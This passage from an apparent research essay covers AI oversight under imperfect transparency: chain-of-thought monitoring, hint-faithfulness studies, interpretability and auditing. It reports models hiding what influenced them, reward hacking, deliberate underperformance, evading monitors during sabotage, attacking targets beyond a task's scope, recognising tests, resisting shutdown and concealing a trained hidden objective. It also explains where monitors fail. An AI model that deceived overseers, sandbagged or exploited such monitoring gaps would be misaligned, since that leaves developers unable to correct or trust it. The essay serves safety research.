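The need comes from the design of the *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. With L layers, the model can therefore carry out a chain of about L dependent steps without writing anything. If it writes T tokens, the chain can have about

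L × T

steps. For 100 layers and 1,000 tokens (invented numbers), that is 100,000 steps instead of 100. Korbak and colleagues conclude that hard enough tasks force a transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory. They expect people to be able to read this memory by default, because the model learned to write from human text.

Experiments partly support this argument. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes later work in which answers often did not depend on the chain of thought at all. They depended on it more when the problem required more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason.

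Even where the argument holds, it guarantees only that *some* of the reasoning is in the text. The coding agent may have to write a lot to work out a repair across forty files, but noticing that the monitor ignores a certain error category is a small step that it could take without writing anything. An overseer can therefore rule out bad reasons only if the harmful plan itself would require long reasoning and the incriminating part would be in the text. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe dangers do require long reasoning, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but regard this as an open question.

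A mere tendency to write out reasoning gives no guarantee, but it has been useful in practice. Models that exploit a flaw in their reward or sabotage a task have often written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They warn that monitorability may be fragile, since training pressure can make written reasoning less informative.

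### Planting a hint

To find out whether a chain of thought leaves something out, researchers need to know what it should contain. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic therefore introduced a known influence. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switched to that option, they assumed the hint had influenced it and checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

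Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, models that had learned to use hints to earn undeserved reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Both models are now old. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an admission in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models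 did not do consistently better.

The kind of hint made a large difference. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options and rarely influenced the models.

| Hint | Cases in which the model admitted using it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this option in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question that appear to contain the answer key | 69.9% |
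| "The automatic grader expects this option" | 77.7% |
| "Unauthorised access to the answer key shows that this is correct" | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints in their chain of thought most often when the hints suggested rule-breaking, which helps an overseer looking for misconduct. They acknowledged social pressure much less often, so the chain of thought is less likely to reveal whether the coding agent approved a patch just because a senior engineer liked it.

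These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an admission. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models. It found admissions in 82.6% of cases overall and in 97.3% of cases with the professor hint, where Claude Sonnet 4 had found them in only 53.9%. A chain of thought can mention the professor and then argue for the same option on other grounds. The word search counts this as an admission, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

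DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in the original experiment. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possibly an updated version of the model. The two studies therefore don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. Šekrst gives a rate of "well under 20%" for the original experiment, which is lower than the average for either model.

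The test also measures whether a chain of thought is complete about one known influence, which is slightly different from whether it is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look again at option B, and it notices a good argument for B that it had missed. If it writes down the argument but not the professor's opinion, its account is faithful but incomplete. If it instead makes up an argument that played no part in its choice, its account is unfaithful. The hint test counts both as failures. A pass is also weak evidence about influences that nobody planted.

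In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model like this might be quite readable to someone looking for sabotage, but someone trying to understand how it solves puzzles would learn much less.

How much an overseer learns also depends on which text they read. A cruder word search by Young found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and the questions don't ask how the model reached them. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer learns far less than a developer who sees the chain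 of thought.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most output lengths.

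*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI ran some monitorability tests without trying to change what the model revealed, and others in which researchers encouraged it to evade the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when encouraged to evade the monitor, Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being detected, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in some successful simulated attacks, the model wrote no chain of thought and only used its tools. These attacks took place at the highest reasoning settings, so letting a model reason in writing does not ensure that it will.

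OpenAI also measures *controllability*, which is how often a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought. A typical task is to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't control what it writes there will have difficulty disguising its thinking. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes GPT-5.2 failing to avoid the word "XOR". The model noted that it had already used the word, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times.

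| Model | Success in controlling its chain of thought | Length of the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750–1,250 tokens |

The first two rows are not comparable with the others because the chain-of-thought lengths differ. In English, 10,000 characters is very roughly 2,500 tokens, and models are less able to control longer chains of thought. The last three rows use the same length, and the rate rises more than 30-fold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and Astra. OpenAI had presented the low scores as good news for safety in March 2026, but the higher rate undercut that reassurance about six months later.

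A model that can disguise its reasoning will not necessarily do so. Inc. Russia reports on an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra, in which models with more control over their chains of thought were not always better at evading monitors. The researchers therefore treat controllability as an indirect sign of risk. Most of the worrying results, according to OpenAI, come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the danger may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' point about models needing to write out their reasoning. But the OpenAI study also found that newer models can increasingly solve difficult tasks without writing out the intermediate steps, so the number of tasks that need little written reasoning is growing.

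OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good evidence only to the extent that the flags don't rely on the chain of thought, because a monitor that relies on it would raise fewer flags for a model that misbehaved just as often but wrote less about it.

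Astra's chain of thought still reveals a good deal when nobody has told the model to hide anything. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a simulated environment to test whether Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. According to the institute, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. An overseer reading that reasoning would have had good reason to intervene.

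The decline has continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Zvi quotes this result in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks such monitoring already has little value where it matters most, or soon will. He accepts that monitors who see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

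Written reasoning is therefore legible to an overseer and often faithful. This makes it useful for finding bad plans, but it can't rule them out, because the hint tests and the results for Astra show that it isn't complete. Preserving it also costs money. In earlier research, OpenAI found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, the extra cost Carlsmith expected.

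### Tracing a computation through the network

Interpretability tools read the activations directly, so they could in principle find a reasoning step that the model never wrote down. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring partly for this reason.

Since most single units respond to many unrelated things, researchers first need a better way to divide up the activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to do this. It rewrites a list of activations **a** as

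**a** = f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ + **e**

Each **d** is a fixed pattern of activations, called a *feature*, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder has many more features than the network has units, but uses only a few of them at a time. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is strong and give it a name, such as "Texas". The last term, **e**, is what the features don't capture, and it limits completeness because nothing in it has a name.

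In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used related methods to trace how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path they traced leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To check it, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the traced path is faithful to the model's computation, because it correctly predicted the effect of the swap.

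The same methods can show that a chain of thought is unfaithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the standard method of carrying the one. The researchers also gave it a cosine problem that it couldn't solve and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote what looked like a calculation, but internally it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it. Šekrst writes that the model "routinely" reasons in ways its text doesn't reflect, but a handful of case studies can't establish how often this happens.

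Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The method is therefore far from providing either a complete account or one that an overseer would have time to read. Carlsmith hopes that large numbers of AI systems could eventually do this work. He thinks interpretability is well suited to automation because researchers can test explanations by experiment. The overseer would then have to trust those systems or find a way to check them.

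### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Another way to evaluate interpretability tools is to hide something in a model and see whether people can find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted *reward models*, the automatic graders that developers use in training, would score highly.

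The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 quirks of these graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of the quirks, but kept a few back. The model exploited those too, although it had never earned a reward for doing so. This suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the aim when asked.

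Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Second | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Third | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Fourth | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams combined methods, examining features from a sparse autoencoder, trying to provoke revealing behaviour from the model, and searching the training data. Sparse autoencoders can help an auditor decide what to search for next. For example, a feature for "quirks of reward models" may be active while the model is writing a recipe.

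This is among the best evidence that people can use a model's internals to discover something about its aims. But it is hard to say how much of the success was due to interpretability. All three successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the quirks in plain English. A harmful aim that arose by accident would not come with documents explaining it. The other group also had only one team, and its failure might have been partly due to its members or to luck.

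The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise and had good reason to expect a problem. The experiment doesn't show how often such teams would raise a false alarm about a harmless model or clear a dangerous one. Of the grades of readability, it supports access to the numbers and a legible, faithful account of one aim. It did not test completeness, since everyone could have missed a second hidden objective, and nobody trained the model against the auditors' tools.

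### Turning activations into sentences

Naming features and following their connections is slow. A quicker approach is to train a second language model to describe the first one's activations in words. In *LatentQA* (2024), by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, the second model learns to answer questions about activations from many examples with known answers. The researchers insert the first model's activations where the second model would normally process some words, then ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether the first model is pretending to be someone.

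For the payment patch, an overseer could take the agent's activations from the moment it chose the unrecorded error category and ask, "What does the agent expect the monitor to do?" The reply would be a sentence that the overseer could read in seconds. A tool like this helps with tracing's two main weaknesses, which are that its output is hard to understand and takes a long time to read.

It is hard to tell whether the sentence is true, because the second model is also a language model and can produce a sensible reply to almost any question. If the activations show that the first model is editing a logging file, the second may guess that the edit is meant to reduce noise, because engineers often edit such files for that reason. That answer would describe reasoning that the first model never did. The same problem arose with the SmartVault's reporter.

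Li and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They found that a translator could do well on the usual benchmarks without seeing the first model's activations, because the answers could be worked out from the input text. In more careful experiments, the descriptions often reflected information held in the translator rather than in the first model. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore no evidence of faithfulness.

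A fairer test is whether the translator can recover something that is in the first model but not in the text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) includes tests of this kind. In one, a model had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it, and the translator had to name the word. The translator had not been trained on activations from any model fine-tuned in this way, but it matched or outperformed earlier tools that look inside the model. This means that such translators can extract some real information.

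Both results can be right. A translator may report a secret word correctly and still make up a motive, in an equally confident tone. The overseer can check the word because the researchers chose it, but checking the motive requires independent evidence. For example, the overseer could change the activations that supposedly represent the motive and see whether the logging edit disappears. A translator is a good source of hypotheses when such a check is available, but without one its account is no more reliable than the note that said "reduce log noise".

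These tests leave the higher grades of readability largely unexamined. A translator answers only the question it is given, so if its reply doesn't mention something, that isn't evidence that the model lacks it. A developer who used the replies as a training signal would also need to know that they stayed accurate during training, which finding a secret word in a finished model doesn't show.

### Replacing today's methods

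Carlsmith calls the third route by far the most speculative. One version would return to something like traditional software, in which the programmer understands a mechanism from having designed it and doesn't need to reverse-engineer it. He doesn't expect anyone to switch before AI reaches roughly human level, because no alternative comes close to matching current machine learning. The hope is that AI systems of about that level could help find a more transparent method in time for superintelligence. He describes the idea as mostly a promissory note that offers little guidance on how to build safer systems now.

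Ruthenis's plan for a readable world model follows this route, but it is still only a plan. The available evidence comes from less ambitious projects that change only part of the usual method.

One way is to have a model write a program instead of an explanation. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into a formal language, such as Python, and then runs the resulting program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer was reached because running it produced the answer. For example, if the question is how many payments the service lost in March, anyone can read the program and see which records it counted. But an ordinary language model still does the translating, and the program doesn't show why that model left out a certain category of error. The method also works only for questions that can be put in formal terms, which excludes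 most of what people ask of an agent.

Another project trains networks that are easier to analyse. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for a simple task, such as closing a piece of text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. What remained was often small enough for a person to follow from input to output.

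This gets closer to completeness than most work on ordinary networks, because the researchers can test whether the small part they kept is enough to do the task. But the tasks were very simple. For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser made the model more readable but less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. GPT-3, an old model, has thousands of times as many.

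Some new designs may make models less readable. Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. A model with 100 layers and eight passes (invented numbers) could carry out 800 dependent steps without writing anything, instead of the 100 it could do in one pass. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write.

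OpenAI says that this technique, which it calls recurrent depth, is mostly or entirely unrelated to Astra's loss of monitorability. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports this claim sceptically. But the OpenAI study described by Inc. Russia lists design choices among the causes of declining transparency, along with greater ability, training methods and the wish to save computing power. A finding about several generations of models doesn't settle what caused the change in one of them. A fair test would compare looped and ordinary versions of the same model.

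Several safety researchers were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). They feared that other companies would adopt looping and take it further, until models did all their reasoning out of sight. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

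## When a solution for the ideal case fails in the real one

In the second step of the two-step approach, researchers have to use tools that read only part of a model and are sometimes wrong. This step relies on the seldom-stated premise that a method that works well with full transparency will still work well with partial transparency.

Let V(m, t) be how well a method m works when the overseer's tools have readability t, from 0 for no transparency to 1 for perfect transparency. The first step finds m*, the method that works best at t = 1. The premise is that V(m*, t) stays high when t falls to the level real tools provide. Treating readability as a single number is a simplification, since an account can be faithful without being complete, but it is enough to show how the premise can fail even when the first step is done correctly.

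### Methods that need every piece

A method *degrades gracefully* if it loses effectiveness gradually as its tools get worse. Rohin Shah preferred schemes like debate to Wentworth's proposal of retargeting the search partly because they degrade gracefully. Suppose the debaters can prove to the judge only that certain units in the network are active. One debater can still point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, and argue that the opponent is probably waiting for a chance to turn on its operators. A developer cannot use a clue like this to retarget a search.

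A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Say a tool reads each relevant piece of a model correctly with probability r, independently of the others. A method that needs all of k pieces works with probability rᵏ, while a method that needs only one of them works with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. With ten pieces:

| Chance of reading each piece correctly | All ten correct | At least one correct |
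|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 30% | 0.0006% | 97% |

The two methods are equally good in the top row, the only row that applies under perfect transparency. The figures in the right-hand column are too optimistic for an agent that keeps its plans where the tool can't read them, because the tool will miss all ten traces.

The methods also fail differently. A debater that finds no clue leaves the judge in roughly the same position as before, but if a developer mistakes some other concept for "what the user intends", they give the model the wrong goal and may believe it is the right one.

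Shah added that, on some background assumptions, debate with such weak tools might not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. Catching 30% of an agent's attempts to hide a failure is useful if the developer withdraws the agent after the first catch. It is much less useful if a single successful attempt causes a catastrophe, because the first attempt has a 70% chance of success.

### Small errors and bad candidates

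If an overseer has a perfect check for misalignment, every model that passes is aligned, however rarely training produces an aligned one. An analysis that assumes perfect transparency can therefore ignore how often training goes wrong. But if the check misses some fraction of misaligned models, then the more often training produces them, the more likely it is that a model that passes is misaligned.

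Suppose a check misses 5% of misaligned models and never rejects an aligned one. Let b be the share of candidate models that are misaligned and q the share of those that the check misses. Then

P(misaligned | passes) = bq / (bq + 1 − b)

A tool that passes every aligned model and 5% of misaligned ones can be very reassuring or hardly reassuring, depending on how often training produces misaligned models. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are misaligned, five of them pass along with the 900 aligned models, so 0.55% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 900 are misaligned, 45 of them pass along with the 100 aligned models, and the figure rises to 31%.

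| Candidates that are misaligned | Check misses none | Check misses 5% | Check misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.55% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0% | 31% | 82% |

The last column assumes that training against the check has raised the miss rate from 5% to 50%. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why such a rise is likely. In its example, 90% of the developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would give a misaligned model that passes. If the developer runs the test only after training and discards any model that fails, half of the models that pass will be aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, the penalty will probably shift misaligned models to nearby weights that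 pass, and the chance of getting an aligned model will stay at about 10%. The aligned half follows from the example's numbers, but the 10% is a guess about how training would behave, as the post notes.

The post compares this with two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate "I want a million pounds" and pays the first person who can. Bob puts up a poster saying he will ask the same question round the next corner, so anybody can look up the answer on the way.

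Discarding models that fail also favours those the test misses, but only by leaving them among the survivors, not by creating new ones. Only 18% of models in this example pass, so the developer will have to pay for between five and six training runs on average to get one that does.

A commenter objected that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. Alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose a developer uses the earlier check, which misses 5% of misaligned models, and it is equally likely that 10% or 90% of the developer's candidates are misaligned. Someone who averages these to 50% will calculate a 4.8% risk that the first model to pass is misaligned. The correct risk is about 16%, the average of 0.55% in the easy case and 31% in the hard case. If the developer has already rejected six models in a row, alignment is almost certainly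 hard, and the risk for the next model that passes is 31%.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* answers that training and testing are not so cleanly separated, because ordinary training already rewards many things that are correlated with alignment. Some measures are better used in training and others better held back for testing, but the developer can use only the held-back ones to find out how aligned the model is.

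All these calculations also assume that the developer knows the miss rate. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that the meaning of a 97% pass rate depends on whether the evaluation detects 60% of problems or 99%. Suppose a model fails 30 of 1,000 test cases and there are no false alarms. The real number of problems is about 50 if the evaluation detects 60% of them, and about 30 if it detects 99%. To measure the miss rate, researchers need models they already know to be misaligned, such as the one that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit its graders. But a check that finds faults researchers planted may be worse at finding faults that arose by accident.

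Using several checks helps if their errors are independent. Two checks that each miss 5% of misaligned models would then miss only 0.25% together, but if both have the same blind spot, they still miss 5%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about shared blind spots in safety assessments produced by AI research agents, which may have the same weights, training data and methods. If the agents' errors are correlated, an assessment can be badly overconfident even if every piece of evidence in it is correct. The researchers also expect training for human approval to leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. These problems can arise even if the agents aren't scheming.

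### When the best method changes

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best, which shows that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others is no longer necessarily desirable. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. A monopolist sells less than competing firms would, and so pollutes less. Breaking up the monopoly is a good policy if the government also taxes pollution, but without the tax it may make things worse.

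An overseer can be in a similar position. Suppose the coding agent plans to hide a failure in 10% of its patches. The overseer can simply reject the patches in which it finds such a plan, or it can also penalise the agent during training. With perfect transparency, penalising is clearly better, because the agent stops making these plans and no work is wasted. Now suppose the tool reads 70% of the agent's reasoning. The penalty halves the number of bad plans, but the ones that remain are all in the part the tool can't read. (The numbers are invented.)

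| Policy | Tool reads everything | Tool reads 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Reject bad patches | No bad patches get through, but 10% of the agent's work is wasted | 3% of patches are bad and get through |
| Reject them and penalise the agent | No bad patches get through and no work is wasted | 5% of patches are bad and get through |

With the weaker tool, the overseer does better without the penalty, even though the penalty is what made the ideal policy best. This would change if the penalty cut bad plans from 10% to 2% rather than to 5%, since only 2% of patches would then be bad and get through. The overseer therefore needs to know how the agent responds to the penalty, a question that doesn't arise in an analysis that assumes perfect transparency.

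An overseer with a perfect transparency tool can publish how it works and let others check it. If the tool has gaps, the overseer may do better to keep the details private, because a model trained on the published description could learn where the gaps are.

Applying Lipsey and Lancaster's theory to overseers is only an analogy, not an established result in alignment research. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* doesn't mention Lipsey and Lancaster, but its advice has the same form. It recommends keeping an imperfect detector out of training altogether, rather than training against it more gently.

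### Proofs that no real system inherits

Cryptographers have also long used a two-step approach. Many schemes need a *hash function*, a program that turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. Nobody can prove that a real hash function is as unpredictable as a truly random one. Cryptographers therefore imagine a *random oracle*, which gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. Everybody, including the attacker, can consult it. They prove that a scheme is secure with the oracle, then replace the oracle with a real hash function.

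Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that the second step can fail for every possible replacement. They begin with a simple case, in which a program holds a secret. When the program receives a message x, it queries the oracle on x and reveals the secret if the answer equals f(x), where f is a particular hash function. With 256-bit answers, a random oracle matches f about once in 10⁷⁷ messages, so the secret is safe. If the programmer replaces the oracle with f, the answers always match and the program reveals its secret to anyone who sends it a message.

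The programmer could avoid this by choosing a different hash function. Canetti and his co-authors therefore constructed schemes that fail whichever function the programmer chooses. The idea is to let the attacker's message s be the description of a function, written fₛ. The program reveals its secret if

O(s) = fₛ(s)

where O is the oracle. If O is random, nobody can find such an s in any realistic number of attempts. But in a real system some function has to stand in for O, and everybody knows its description. An attacker who sends that description as s makes the two sides equal. One difficulty is that running whatever function an attacker describes might take too long. In the full construction, the attacker supplies a short proof of the result, which the program can check quickly.

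Canetti and colleagues used this method to construct signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function. They can alter almost any scheme in this way without weakening it in the ideal case. They call the resulting schemes "unnatural" and don't claim that any published scheme has the same flaw. But they showed that a scheme can have a structural flaw despite a security proof with a random oracle. Many cryptographers had believed that such a proof at least ruled out flaws of this kind.

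Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about what their result implied that they wrote separate conclusions. Canetti called the random oracle a bad abstraction because a scheme's success with it predicts so little about real systems. Goldreich accepted it as a sanity check for discarding schemes that fail with a random oracle, but held that passing proves nothing about a scheme's implementations. Halevi considered it a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards based on schemes with random-oracle proofs to standards based on schemes without them. He wanted to know why the method seemed to work so well, and rejected pure luck as the explanation. He thought that attacks might still turn up, though this became less likely as time passed, or that the schemes in use might share some helpful feature that nobody had identified.

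Seventeen years later, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued in *The random oracle model* that there was still no evidence that a scheme whose proof needs a random oracle is weaker in practice. Some attempts to avoid random oracles had introduced weaknesses that the original schemes didn't have. Cryptographers still teach the method. In the university lecture *CS 594*, Block (2026) calls the model demonstrably "wrong" and quotes the statistician George Box's remark that some wrong models are useful.

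It is easy to invent an oversight scheme with the same defect. Suppose an agent may resubmit a plan as often as it likes, and once the overseer's tool finds the plan harmless, the overseer never checks it again. With a perfect tool this is safe, because a harmful plan never passes. If the tool has a chance q of missing the harm each time, independently of the other attempts, the chance that a harmful plan passes at least once in n attempts is

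1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.001, this probability is 63% after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. For any q above zero, it approaches 1 as attempts increase, so the scheme is safe only if the tool is perfect. The scheme is contrived, as the cryptographers' were, and a limit on resubmissions would largely fix it. But someone who had only checked the scheme against a perfect tool would have no reason to add the limit.

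Alignment researchers do draw on cryptography. Christiano compares his search for failure stories with early cryptography, when people told stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into definitions. But he uses the comparison to defend working with imprecise problems, not to ask whether an ideal overseer has a safe implementation. Using cryptography to think about that question is only an analogy, like the comparison with economics.

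Goldreich's view applies well to alignment, because researchers can discard a method that fails even with perfect transparency. Halevi's applies less well, because his confidence rested on real schemes that attackers had tried and failed to break. Nobody has been able to implement a method that assumes perfect transparency, so such methods have no comparable record.

### Who builds the tools

Assuming perfect transparency can also distort research priorities. If a plan begins with a tool that reads the agent, building that tool may be most of the difficulty, and the plan's author can leave it to someone else. This resembles the empty solutions that unbounded analysis can produce, except that here everyone can see what is missing. Carlsmith writes that existing plans for read and write access mostly amount to hoping for significant breakthroughs or for help from AI systems.

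Some of the people expected to supply the tools have become doubtful. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and helped found the field. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

In December 2025 his team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advised researchers instead to start from present models, choose a goal that matters for safety, and measure progress on a *proxy task*, a stand-in for the goal that they can test now. It recommended that they then use the simplest method that works, even if it involves no interpretability. For example, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, the team read its chain of thought and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they stated clearly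 that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Partial understanding of a model was also enough in a case from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders were no better than a simpler method for finding the pattern.

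The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed a network's activations. The team improved these scores without learning what they meant for safety. It learned more by testing a prediction that detectors built from the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, and the team then reduced its work on the method.

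A method that works on a proxy task can also fail on the real one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that scores perfectly on a benchmark because the liars in it think "I should lie now", but then misses a model that deceives strategically. Researchers can't avoid proxies, since nobody can safely test the real thing. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. But a mistaken alignment assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

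A theorist who assumes perfect transparency has to show that results for ideal tools carry over to real ones. Pragmatic researchers face a similar gap between today's models and future ones, but they find out quickly when a method fails on the proxy, as happened with the detectors.

Other critics think the pragmatic approach isn't ambitious enough. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to say in advance how their work would change the world, and complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve misalignment. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan those improvements would serve. Its author can see how full understanding would be a large part of a plan like retargeting the search, but doesn't see an equivalent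 plan for pragmatic work.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to finding a software fault by printing out one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that developers who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. As evidence of progress, he notes that an explanation from 2022 involved more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, while recent explanations of similarly complex behaviour involve only about half a dozen channels and units. However, the recent explanations are of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, not ordinary ones. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

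A commenter answered that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of even one answer means ruling out hidden structure everywhere in the model. If Gao would accept good but incomplete arguments, the commenter saw little difference between his approach and the pragmatic one. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that pragmatic tools are useful only up to a point because relying on them creates pressure for models to become harder to read. In this commenter's view, someone who understands the model might be able to correct the cause of a problem instead of training against a warning sign.

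*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* holds that each side of the dispute has noticed something important and missed something. The dispute matters for plans that start from perfect transparency mostly because they depend on that transparency to different degrees. Retargeting the search needs something close to Gao's goal of full understanding, at least for the relevant parts of the model. A debate in which one debater can point to an active unit can already use pragmatic tools. The less likely full understanding seems, the more one should favour methods that remain useful without it.

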